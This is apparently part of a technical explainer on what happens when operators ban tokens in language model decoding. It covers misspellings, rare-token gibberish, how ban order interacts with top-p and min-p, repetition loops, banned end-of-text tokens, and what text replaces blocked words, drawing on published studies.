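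The mask didn't always do this much damage. Quality ratings varied more under the mask than under any other method, and the masked description of elephants without "U" is choppy but readable. Partial backtracking also had flaws. With "A" banned, it produced "Lizone Jocundity" as a name for the Mona Lisa. The experiment is small, and each text received only one rating. Its prompts also named the forbidden letter, so it tested a mask combined with an instruction, whereas many operators ban tokens without mentioning the ban in the prompt.

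Models can avoid a letter without misspelling if they have extra training and their output is checked. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used several models to rewrite F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* while banning every token that contained an "e". In Llama 3 8B's version, 36.4% of the words were missing from standard dictionaries, compared with 35.6% in the original. Both figures are high because they include names and obsolete words. The researchers had first trained the model on pairs of paraphrases. Their program also followed 20 candidate continuations at a time, kept whichever of ten versions was closest to the original in meaning, and ran the result through a grammar checker.

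The paraphrase training mattered most. In a test on the first 200 paragraphs, removing it raised the share of words missing from dictionaries from 35% to 63% and made grammar mistakes about 30 times as common. Dropping the multiple candidates and versions had almost no effect. The ban was the same in every case, so the misspellings depended heavily on how well the model could rephrase the sentence.

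Rephrasing doesn't help if the ban removes nearly every word. English has a few words without a, e, i, o or u, such as "my" and "rhythm", but too few to retell a novel. When Balasubramanian and colleagues banned all five vowels, the model wrote a long run of round brackets.

Banning a list of ordinary words can cause similar faults. Paech and colleagues banned thousands of overused words and phrases by their tokens while Gemma-3-12B wrote fiction. They report severe repetition, spelling and grammar faults, and incoherence.

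### The same word in another form

A model may also evade a ban without producing gibberish, by writing the forbidden word in a correct form that the list doesn't cover. Jon and colleagues measured this with a translation model trained to avoid a list of words supplied with each sentence. Only 9% of the forbidden words appeared exactly as listed, but 34% appeared when other forms of the same word were counted. Czech words have many endings, so another form is usually available. In one sentence with eight forbidden words, the model used four of them with different endings and changed the spelling of a fifth from "diskusi" to "diskuzi".

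In another sentence, the model put a quotation mark in front of the forbidden word, which changed how the tokenizer split it, so the word reappeared in pieces that weren't on the list. Jon and colleagues tried training the model on word stems instead of exact forms, which narrowed the gap between the two counts from 25 percentage points to 17. But more forbidden words got through (39%, counting all forms), and the translations were worse. These rates come from a trained model, not a mask, so they don't measure how often a token ban would fail, but any list of exact forms has the same omissions.

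In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) found that models also switch between different token sequences for the same word when no ban is in place. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and asked ten open models to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, a noticeable share of the answers contained the original word written with different tokens. For example, "unbelievable", normally a single token, could come back as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call these phantom edits. They argue that the models treat a new sequence of tokens as a new word, and that some apparent reasoning failures therefore come from the tokenizer.

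The evidence for that argument is weaker than the evidence that the spellings vary. In a closer look at Gemma3-4B, about 72% of the phantom edits swapped a single token for another, typically the versions of a word with and without a space in front. A model could produce the same swap by copying the word and leaving out the bracket, without attempting a replacement.

Ayoobi and colleagues then banned the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. This ban improved the results. The rate of phantom edits fell to between 0% and about 5% in every model, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The remaining phantom edits used spellings that the ban didn't cover.

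Banning a whole script has a similar gap. *CHERRY* points out that a model restricted to one script can still write foreign-language words in the permitted letters.

### Rare tokens from the tail

Misspellings resemble the banned word, but a ban can also produce symbols unrelated to the text, because it makes all the improbable tokens more likely, as it did with " purple" in the soup example.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail what the tail contains. ZAYA1-8B is a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra, with a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens. During its development, some of its written reasoning contained single tokens that made no sense. While counting brackets in a logic puzzle, for example, it would produce a Chinese character, an Ethiopic letter or an unused slot in the vocabulary. It then usually continued its reasoning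 normally.

No ban was active at the time. In four of the seven examples in the report, the most probable token was "the". The top three candidates together had a median probability of 70% at these points, and much of the rest was in the tail of the distribution. To flag gibberish, Washbourne and colleagues looked for rare tokens whose probability was less than about a seventh of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, or less than one in two million.

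Any single improbable token should almost never appear, but the vocabulary contains a great many of them. If 200,000 tokens each had a probability of one in two million, the model would draw one of them 10% of the time. Washbourne and colleagues explain the stray tokens as occasional draws from this large set of improbable choices. Banning the top three candidates at such a point would have made every remaining token about 3.3 times as likely.

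The intrusions were brief, but Washbourne and colleagues think training was likely to reinforce them, because the model earned a reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning contained gibberish. Some of their checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) were badly affected, but a finished model may have less gibberish among its low-probability tokens.

The tail can also begin after only about a dozen tokens. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) lists a model's 13 likeliest tokens after "The capital of France is" and stops there partly because the tokens beyond that point are noise. Banning "Paris" and the other 12 could therefore make even greedy decoding choose a noise token.

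### Whether the filter runs before or after the ban

Sampling filters such as top-p are meant to exclude low-probability tokens. Another filter, min-p, drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. When Washbourne and colleagues applied min-p with a fraction of 0.00001 to their worst checkpoint, the share of responses with flagged gibberish fell from 19.9% to 0.1%.

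When an operator bans a token, the result depends on which step comes first. In an invented example, the text so far is "Once upon a". The token " time" has a probability of 97%, " midnight" 1.2%, " while" 0.6% and " hill" 0.2%. Another 10,000 tokens that make no sense here share the remaining 1% equally. The table shows the chance that the model picks one of these nonsense tokens after the operator bans " time".

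| Filter | Filter first, then ban | Ban first, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Top-p at 95% | No tokens left | 30% |
| Min-p at 0.05 | No tokens left | 0% |
| Min-p at 0.00001 | 0% | 33% |

If top-p runs first, it keeps only " time", and the ban then removes it, leaving nothing to choose from. If the ban runs first, the three sensible words rise to a combined 67%, and top-p must include 8,500 nonsense tokens to reach 95%. Top-p fails here because it uses total probability, and the nonsense tokens together have a lot of it.

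Min-p compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, so the combined probability of many unlikely tokens doesn't affect which ones it keeps. With a setting of 0.05, it also keeps only " time" if it runs before the ban. If it runs after the ban, " midnight" is the most likely token at 40%, so the cutoff is 2% and only the three sensible words pass.

At 0.00001, it works better to run min-p before the ban instead of after it. Each nonsense token has about a millionth of the probability of " time", so min-p removes it if " time" is still there. After the ban, min-p compares tokens with " midnight", which was only about 12,000 times as likely as each nonsense token, so all 10,000 pass. The very low setting that worked for ZAYA1-8B might therefore give little protection once a ban removes the leading token.

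In practice, the ban usually runs before filters such as top-p and min-p. According to its documentation, vLLM, a program for running open models, applies banned words and logit bias near the start of the process, before repetition penalties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Sampling & Decoding Algorithms*, a guide for vLLM users, puts temperature, top-p and min-p after those penalties. People who write their own decoding code can choose either order, but if they run a strict filter first, they need a rule for steps where the ban removes every token the filter left.

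Filters such as min-p don't help greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. According to vLLM's *logits processors* page, a mask can change which token that is, but min-p never does. If a ban removes every sensible token, min-p compares the remaining tokens only with each other and always keeps the most probable one, however improbable it was before the ban.

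## How a ban leads to repetition and text that never ends

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same short passage until it reaches the length limit. Most of the tokens in a loop had a very high probability, unlike those in gibberish, which mostly had a low one. Models fell into such loops long before anyone banned tokens. A ban can make a model more likely to enter a loop, and it can also prevent the model from leaving one.

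### Why models repeat themselves

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) in the continuations of a model of that time were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 0.5% in human text. They mainly blamed the standard training objective. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, instead pointed to repetition in the training data. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a set of instructions and responses with little repetition cut the share of repeated two-token runs in its output from 48% to 15%, while a more repetitive set raised it to 54%. So chat models may loop less partly because of what is in their training conversations.

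Some of the repetition comes from a normally useful circuit called the induction head. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this small circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a text has already mentioned Michael Jordan, this helps the model continue the next "Michael" with "Jordan". But once the model has written a sentence twice, the same circuit makes a third copy more likely. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second mechanism, in which the model's attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as newlines.

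Each copy makes the next one more likely. In one example from *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), the probability of a word in a repeated sentence rose almost steadily with the number of earlier copies. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended this kind of measurement to eleven open models by repeating passages up to 200 times. They also showed why some loops never end. The chance of completing another copy is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a passage has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the model completes one more copy 36% of the time and ten more about once in 28,500 tries. A model sampling from its full distribution would therefore soon leave this loop.

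With top-p at 90%, the model would never leave the repetition, because the repeated token alone holds at least 90% of the probability and no other token can be drawn. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. In their tests, top-p at 90% locked 71% to 100% of the passages through the last ten repetitions, while sampling from the full distribution locked none. Greedy decoding locks earlier, as soon as the repeated token ranks first at every step.

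By 2023 loops had become fairly rare in the best chat models, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school math contest. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, assembled 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading closed models of 2025, looped on 5% to 7%, and neither looped at all on two ordinary benchmarks.

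### How a ban can start a loop

Suppose a model has set out the facts of a problem and would next write " Therefore", but the operator has banned that token. The model writes something less natural instead, and the text is then slightly unlike anything it would have written without the ban. No next sentence is especially likely, so the model restates one of the facts. That brings the text back to the point where " Therefore" belongs. The ban blocks the token again, and the model is now more likely to restate the fact than it was the first time.

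This sequence is an inference, but experiments without bans support parts of it. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested what models do when they have no good continuation. They asked for lists longer than the true answer, such as 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. Small models mostly repeated items. Larger models more often invented new ones, but within one long answer even the best models tended to move from correct items to invented ones and finally to repetition. A forced synonym is a much milder problem than a request for twenty nonexistent colors, so a ban would probably have to act many times, or at a critical point, to have a similar effect.

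Pipis and colleagues explain how a model can get stuck even when it gives most of its probability to useful steps. In the training data for their simplified task, each step goes forward with a probability of 70% and back to the start with a probability of 30%. At a junction with five paths, the model can't identify the correct one, so it splits the 70% evenly and gives each path 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single step, so greedy decoding chooses it. A small model trained on this task kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, whereas guessing a path would have succeeded 20% of the time.

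A ban could have the same effect even when the model gives the right step the highest probability. If " Therefore" has a probability of 70% and a restatement has 30%, banning " Therefore" makes the restatement the top choice. The model usually has more than two options, which is why most bans don't have this effect.

Once the loop has begun, the ban also makes it harder for the model to leave. The table shows an invented step inside a loop, where the model could either repeat itself or move on with " Therefore". The ban runs before top-p, as it usually does in practice.

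| Next token | No ban | No ban, top-p at 90% | " Therefore" banned | " Therefore" banned, top-p at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that continues the loop | 70% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| " Therefore" | 25% | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 5% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

The model has about a one in four chance of leaving the loop at this step without the ban, and no chance with the ban and top-p. In general, top-p with a threshold of π leaves only the repeated token when that token's probability reaches π. If a ban first removes tokens with a total probability of *m*, an original probability of π(1 − *m*) is enough. In this example, the requirement falls from 90% to 67.5%, so the model needs fewer repetitions to get stuck.

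Turning off top-p restores a 6.7% chance of escape, but only through low-probability tokens, which can introduce the gibberish that top-p is meant to exclude.

### Loops in masked models

Kamijo and colleagues examined 64 grade-school math problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved normally but failed under their mildest mask, which bans only the model's top choice at the start of each word. An arithmetic slip was rarely the only problem. In many cases the model never reached a final answer line, which they call derailment, or it repeated a short fragment until it ran out of tokens. Less often, it confidently gave a wrong answer. They don't report how many of the 64 problems fell into each group.

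In one problem, the task is to find the average time that a cat and a dog take to eat. Without the mask, the model calculates that the cat takes 30 minutes and the dog two-thirds of that, or 20, so the average is 25. With the mask, it halves 60 to get 30, halves 30 to get 15, returns to the cat's time, gives an average of 30 and starts halving again. The divisions are correct, but in the printed excerpt the model never adds the two times or writes an answer line.

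In the other example, the model lists ways to write 216 as a sum. It begins with 200+16, splits the 16 into 10+6, splits the 6 into 5+1, and then adds a zero to the end. It continues until it reaches the token limit. Each item copies the one before it and splits the last number, and the pattern can continue indefinitely because another zero can always be added to a sum. This is not strictly a repetition loop, because every item is new.

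When Kamijo and colleagues doubled the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the model still filled it and didn't solve noticeably more problems. The mask isn't solely responsible, because this model often ran to the limit without one too. Other models stopped normally but wrote longer answers. When the mask banned the top eight candidates at each word, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 wrote answers 2.4 to 2.9 times as long as their unmasked ones.

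These tests used a mask that changes at every word, whereas most operators ban a fixed list. The evidence of loops under fixed lists is mostly anecdotal. In the forum thread *Constrain generation to a pre-defined vocabulary* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a user describes restricting a multilingual version of the model BART to one language's vocabulary. The output was gibberish full of repeated word pairs. The user had also blocked any run of three tokens from appearing twice, so the model couldn't repeat anything longer than a pair. When the user banned only the other language's tokens, rather than everything outside the chosen vocabulary, the output improved but was still "not quite right". Schmalbach also got a loop with a logit bias of −100, and Paech and colleagues saw severe repetition when they banned thousands of phrases by their tokens.

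### Banning the token that ends the text

A model can often replace a banned word with a synonym, but the special token that ends a reply has no synonym. If an operator bans that token, the model has to keep writing until the program cuts it off, even if the reply is already complete. Reasoning models have a similar token that ends their reasoning and starts the answer.

Some researchers ban that token on purpose. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so to make a model spend longer on hard problems. Whenever it tried to stop reasoning, they suppressed the end-of-thinking token and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and this led it to recount and find the third. The method raised accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The benefit flattened out when they suppressed the token six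 times, and they report, without giving a rate, that doing so too often can lead to repetitive loops. They also used greedy decoding by default, which makes loops more likely.

The added word may also contribute. Duan and colleagues found that words such as "Wait" and "But" cluster just before many loops in reasoning models. At that stage, the model restates the same ideas, and it starts repeating the exact text only later. The clustering doesn't prove that these words cause loops, since a model that is already stuck would also write "Wait" more often.

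Even without a loop, forced reasoning can make answers worse. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applied the same technique to a DeepSeek-R1-type reasoning model, forcing it to continue up to 20 times. Average reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, while accuracy fell steadily. According to the paper, accuracy fell because the additional text often overwrote useful work instead of extending it.

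An operator can also block the ending without meaning to. Many developers ask a model to answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and use a mask to rule out anything that would break the format, so the reply can't end until the JSON is complete. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documentation page warns developers who use JSON mode to ask for JSON in the prompt too, because otherwise the model may produce an "unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. The interface now returns an error if "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

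The page doesn't explain why the model produces whitespace, but JSON's format suggests a reason. A model that hasn't been told to write JSON gives most of its probability to ordinary prose, which the mask blocks. JSON allows spaces and line breaks between its elements, so whitespace is often the most likely token left. Adding whitespace doesn't bring the JSON any closer to completion, so the model has the same choice at the next step, with more whitespace to copy.

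Asking for JSON doesn't always prevent the problem. In *Malformed Function Calling JSON response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who had asked for it several times in the prompt still got replies filled with tabs and newlines about 20% of the time, and more often when the expected reply was long. Outlines, a program that forces open models to follow a format, had a similar fault. In *Provide more restrictive defaults for white space patterns in JSON*, rlouf (2024) asked for a limit on consecutive spaces and newlines. According to an example given with the fix, if the correct indentation is 12 spaces, a model often gives a high probability to a 13th, then to a 14th, and never stops adding them. The mask permits the correct next token in that case, but it also permits the extra spaces.

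### How forcing a different token can stop a loop

Replacing tokens can also stop repetition. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, had a Llama model write 1,000 continuations of 200 tokens each and picked out those in which one short pattern took up most of the text. They replaced the first two tokens of the first loop in each with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, then let the model continue from there. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling at 90%, and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

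Some of the improvement under sampling may come from sampling again, since most texts don't loop. That can't explain the result for greedy decoding, which always continues the same text in the same way. Changing two tokens under greedy decoding was enough to prevent more than half of the loops. The method can't be used directly while the model is still writing, because it needs the finished text to find where the loop started.

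Lee and colleagues also give a formula that explains why the same kind of intervention can work in both directions. At any step in a loop, let *a* be the total probability of the tokens that continue it and *e* that of the tokens that leave it, counting only tokens that the model can actually draw. The chance of staying in the loop is

a / (a + e).

Banning a token that would end the loop lowers *e* and makes the model more likely to stay in it, while banning a token that continues the loop lowers *a* and makes the model more likely to leave. In the earlier table, banning " Therefore" raised the chance of repeating from 70% to 93.3%. Banning the repeated token instead would reduce that chance to zero and raise the chance of " Therefore" to 83%. An ordinary ban list is the same at every step, so it blocks any of these tokens that are on it, whether they would continue the loop or end it.

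The effect also depends on which token replaces the original. Lee and colleagues chose replacements from the top two candidates, so the text remained plausible, and they changed it at only two steps. A long ban list may force the model to choose much lower-ranked tokens, and to do so again in the next sentence.

By this reasoning, the mask that Kamijo and colleagues used should break many loops, because it bans the most likely token at each word start, even when that token would continue a loop. But loops still occurred. Both of their printed examples consist largely of numbers, which the mask can fail to block, so it may have left much of each loop intact while still blocking the words that would have ended it.

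Some samplers penalize tokens for continuing a repeat. DRY, which is popular among people who run models on their own computers, subtracts more from a token's logit the longer the repeated passage it would extend. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Chen and Wang found that DRY therefore misses loops in text such as JSON, where those characters are only a few tokens apart. They added a penalty that grows with the number of times a passage has recurred. This reduced loops from 167 to 34 across 1,800 pieces of structured text from five models, and none of the remaining loops ran to the length limit. DRY's original penalty lowered accuracy on two sets of math problems by between 2.5 and 14.2 percentage points, but the new penalty did not when used in its place.

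A cruder penalty can cause the repetition it is meant to prevent. The frequency penalty, a common setting, lowers a token's logit further each time the token appears, even if nothing is looping. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested it on the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a value of 0.3 and greedy decoding. At that setting, a token that has appeared 50 times loses 15 points, which divides its odds by more than three million, so the penalty effectively bans the most common tokens in a long piece of reasoning. The model then repeated a single token until the penalty on it grew too large, switched to another, and repeated that one.

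## Profanity, personal data, stray code and false statements: what replaces the blocked text

A ban on certain tokens doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The next most likely tokens replace the banned ones, so the output can be fluent but still wrong, offensive or off topic.

### When the next candidate is false

In 2023 Shapley tested two OpenAI models, both since surpassed by newer ones. With the word "two" banned, GPT-3.5 answered that humans have four hands, while GPT-4 tried "too", "to" and "twp". The most likely remaining output was another number for GPT-3.5 and something that looked or sounded like "two" for GPT-4. These are single anecdotes, so they don't show that better models evade a ban where weaker ones state a falsehood.

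Shapley also asked the model to repeat each of 10,000 common words while banning that word. The replacements were synonyms, rhymes, anagrams and associated words; "belgians", for example, gave chocolate, waffles and fries. Of these, only the synonyms make usable substitutes. But these requests gave the model no sentence to fit the replacement into. In ordinary prose, the grammar and the subject would rule out most of the rhymes and anagrams.

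Whether a ban produces a falsehood depends on which other tokens the model finds likely. In Latitude's test on the capital of France, GPT-3's five most likely first tokens were " Paris" and " par", followed by " France", " The" and " fr" at just under 2% each. None of these named another city, which is probably why the model produced "France is a country", a true statement that doesn't answer the question. A ban is riskier when the answer is a small number, because any other small number would be a grammatical but wrong answer.

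The replacement is often fine. In *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer banned "Engine", and GPT-4o mini changed the title "Whispers of the Engine Guru" to "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". "Guru" wasn't banned, but it became "Wizard" because the model chose that word after "Wrench" was already in place. The developer asked whether there was any way to tell that a ban had altered the output.

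You can't reliably find out which tokens are banned by asking the model. The mask acts on the logits after the model has computed them, so the only trace the model can see is any odd word that ends up in the text. One forum user tested this on GPT-4o by banning "I", "I'm" and "I'll". The user told the model that a logit bias was blocking one personal pronoun, and asked it to work out which one and finish with a synonym for it.

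GPT-4o proposed a sensible test: filling the gap in sentences such as "___ am here to help", where only "I" fits. It then wrote that the missing pronoun could be "you", as in "You are here to help", and offered "thou" as the synonym. The user thought that the model had been about to name "I", that the ban diverted it to "you", and that it then continued from that mistake. This is plausible, but it was one run, and the model may have guessed wrong. It could also have written "the first-person pronoun", which the ban allowed. Another user pointed out that after writing "you", the model should be able to rule it out as the banned word.

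### Where profanity, personal data and code may come from

The list Roush and colleagues published in 2022 included profanity, potentially identifying information and computer code. These aren't close to an ordinary word in the way that "wrench" is close to "engine".

The most likely explanation is that the model falls back on other kinds of text in its training data, which includes forum arguments, contact pages and programs as well as novels. A prompt makes one kind of text far more probable than the rest, but the others keep a nonzero probability. If a ban removes the likely ways of continuing a story, every remaining token becomes more probable, including the first token of an insult or a line of code. Once a single curly bracket appears, another line of code can become more likely than a return to the story.

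In OpenAI's *Using logit bias to define token probability*, banning tokens switches the output from a fairy tale to a line from a memorized Poe poem. This example is harmless, but in principle the same kind of switch could produce a memorized email address.

For profanity, some measurements support the idea that toxic tokens are mostly improbable ones. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) varied the sampling settings of two older models, GPT-2 Large and CTRL, and scored the toxicity of their output. On ordinary creative-writing prompts, raising top-p didn't affect toxicity until top-p reached 90% for GPT-2 Large and 80% for CTRL. The paper concludes that toxic tokens mostly sit in the least likely 10% or 20% of the distribution, which top-p normally cuts off.

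A ban weakens that protection. Suppose the banned tokens are the most likely ones and have a total probability of *m*. If the ban runs before top-p, as it usually does, a threshold of *p* keeps the remaining tokens up to the point where the original cumulative probability, including the banned tokens, reaches *m* + *p*(1 − *m*). The table shows this for top-p at 90%.

| Banned mass *m* | Top-p reaches this far into the original distribution | Share of draws from the original last 10% |
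|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 100% |

The final column shows how quickly a heavy ban leads the model to choose tokens from that last 10%, where GPT-2's profanity was. It isn't a rate of profanity, because most tokens there are not swear words.

There is also good evidence that the profanity comes from the training data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that rates rudeness and disrespect from 0 to 1. They counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5, and 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data did. With no prompt, the most toxic of 100 short texts by GPT-2 scored 0.65 on average. They then trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of either the most toxic or the least toxic documents available. The chance of at least one toxic text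 in 25 unprompted attempts rose from 33% to 93% after training on the most toxic documents, and fell from 33% to 9% after training on the least toxic.

The filters may also have contributed. Several of the most common English swear words contain no "e", so a filter that bans that letter allows them but blocks many politer alternatives. It also allows digits, including phone numbers, and most of the symbols used in code, including brackets. When another group banned all five vowels, as described earlier, the model wrote a long run of round brackets. A filter like that can produce code-like output even if the model has no hidden tendency to write programs. Roush and colleagues didn't record which filters produced which output, so we can't separate the two explanations in their case.

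### What models write with almost no prompt

If models fall back on familiar kinds of text, this should be visible in their output when the prompt gives them almost no guidance. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tested sixteen open models from four families. They used 36 openings that named no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and left out the markers that normally format a message as part of a chat. They collected 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

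Programming and mathematics were among the five most common subjects in every model family. Together they made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output, 22.7% of the output of Alibaba's Qwen models and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama leaned toward literature, which made up 9.1% of its output. Kwon and Zou suggest that the training data contain a lot of mathematics and code. Code is therefore close to a default subject for some recent models, so it is less surprising that code might appear when a ban blocks something else.

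Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the text. They found this in 6.8% of texts, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and over 96% of the degenerate texts ran to the length limit. For GPT-OSS, 34% of the repeated phrases were an empty code block. Qwen and GPT-OSS also often repeated polite closing phrases such as "let me know".

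Kwon and Zou also noticed social media accounts and email addresses in degenerate text. They searched for these and estimated their rate at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were invalid or invented, but one Llama text repeated Facebook and Instagram addresses that led to real personal accounts in January 2026. A DeepSeek text repeated a math question and its solution in a format for storing ChatGPT conversations. Kwon and Zou couldn't tell whether the model had memorized this from its training data or made it up.

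Unrestricted models also produce two of the three kinds of output, code and personal data. The study provides little evidence about profanity because Kwon and Zou filtered sensitive words out of the dataset.

All of this is indirect evidence about bans. Kwon and Zou removed the prompt, whereas an operator who bans tokens leaves it in place. The prompt makes a large difference. When Kwon and Zou put one of the same openings into the usual chat format, models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss. That format seems to strongly limit a model to one kind of text, and banning a few words would probably do little to change that. GPT-2 had no chat format, which may be one reason Roush and colleagues saw such varied output. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of how often the same model produces profanity or personal data with and without a ban.

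Newer models have also had training meant to discourage profanity, though they may still be able to produce the words. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, to avoid toxic continuations of "This man is a". The continuations were two tokens long, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of any word on a list of mostly swear words.

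Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. It directly corrects a bad output only when the model produces one, which soon became rare. A method that searched for bad outputs lowered the probability much further.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) examined 426 prompts that would have led the open model Pythia-1B to write a toxic word. Training on human preferences reduced the average probability of toxic tokens only from 0.16 to 0.13. These are small models with brief training, and the words could be far less probable in a current commercial model. But even improbable words can still appear when a heavy filter blocks the likelier ones.

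### Banning profanity itself

Many operators ban tokens to prevent swearing. Gehman and colleagues tested such a ban on the smallest version of GPT-2, using a public list of profanity, slurs and sexual terms. Their filter blocked only the token that would complete a listed word, so the word's earlier tokens could still be used in other words. The table shows the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, and includes a version of the model further trained on non-toxic documents for comparison.

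| Prompt | No filter | Word filter | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 27% | 9% |
| Non-toxic | 48% | 43% | 23% |
| Toxic | 88% | 81% | 59% |

The filter helped slightly in every case. Gehman and colleagues note that classifiers of this kind rely heavily on swear words, so the scores should, if anything, overstate the benefit. Insults and threats can be written without any listed word, and web text contains many disguised spellings. Without any filter, GPT-3 and CTRL sometimes wrote swear words with dollar signs or dashes in place of letters, which a list of exact words would miss.

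The prompt also matters. According to *Leashing the Inner Demons*, toxic tokens are among the most likely candidates after a toxic prompt, so the replacement for a banned swear word may well be another insult. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the filtered one, to produce at least one highly toxic text. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others were innocent phrases, such as "full of", that stopped just before a likely swear word.

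The same list had a much larger effect in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024), which combined a ban on its 403 words with a method that steers the model away from toxic text during decoding. Adding the ban lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.426 with steering alone to 0.178, whereas Gehman and colleagues' filter had lowered it only from 0.75 to 0.68 on toxic prompts. Perhaps the steering had already made the toxic alternatives less likely, leaving fewer of them to replace the banned words. But perplexity rose considerably, and the text may have become less coherent, according to the paper.

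How a filter handles words that span several tokens could also matter a lot. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the list's 403 terms correspond to only 55 single tokens in the vocabulary it used. An operator who bans only single tokens therefore leaves most of the list unenforced.

Lu and Lam (2024), in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, made the opposite choice and banned every piece of every word on a different list, whose 254 words split into 404 tokens. They applied the ban to NSFW-3B, a model trained to swear, and had GPT-4 rate the toxicity of its small talk from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.66 with a quarter of the tokens banned, to 0.48 with half and to 0.13 with all of them. Human judges preferred the restricted model's replies in 76% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the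 criterion.

Lu and Lam also tried generating a new reply whenever GPT-4 judged one toxic. In more than 80% of cases, none of the three retries was clean. Discarding whole replies rarely works when a model swears in nearly all of them, so the mask had a clear advantage here.

The list covered 72% of the toxic words that NSFW-3B used, but some of the sample replies are less reassuring than the scores. When the other speaker mentioned liking horses, the unrestricted model praised horses and swore. The restricted model gave a clean but irrelevant reply about people talking to machines. In an exchange about exercise, the unrestricted model didn't swear, while the restricted one called the other speaker a moron and swore. Lu and Lam marked the restricted reply as clean. They acknowledge that the ban can change a reply's meaning, but they don't explain how a swear word got through, and they may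 have printed the two replies in the wrong order.

The same ban did little damage to a version of Llama 3.1 that was already non-toxic. Human judges slightly preferred the restricted replies, though only the difference in informativeness was statistically significant. Overlap with human replies fell from 53.7 to 49.7 on a standard scale for one version of the test conversations and barely changed for another. The replies also became more varied, with the share of distinct words rising from 0.23 to 0.32. Lu and Lam think this is because some of the banned pieces are common ones that also appear in ordinary words. Banning such pieces would normally be a concern, but short, casual replies can easily be worded in other ways.

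Removing the words from the training data has limits too. Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-1B from scratch after replacing every document that contained a word from a banned list. The chance that at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic fell from 59% to 45%. It fell from 56% to 46% when measured with a second classifier, designed to detect stereotyping and other abuse without swear words.

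## How much reasoning, knowledge and programming survive

A model under a ban can write fluent sentences and still reach a wrong answer. Kamijo and colleagues tested this most systematically, with a method they call Taboo. They ran it on four families of open models and four benchmarks, and counted how many problems each model still solved when the mask kept blocking its most likely words.

### Banning the first choice at every word

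The mask acts whenever the model's most likely next token would begin a new word. It bans the 1, 2, 4 or 8 most likely tokens, depending on the setting, and greedy decoding picks the most likely token that remains. The model then finishes the word with no tokens banned, because the same kind of ban in mid-word ruined nearly every answer. The prompt doesn't mention the ban, because if it told the model to avoid certain words, a failure could mean either that the model ignored the instruction or that it could no longer reason.

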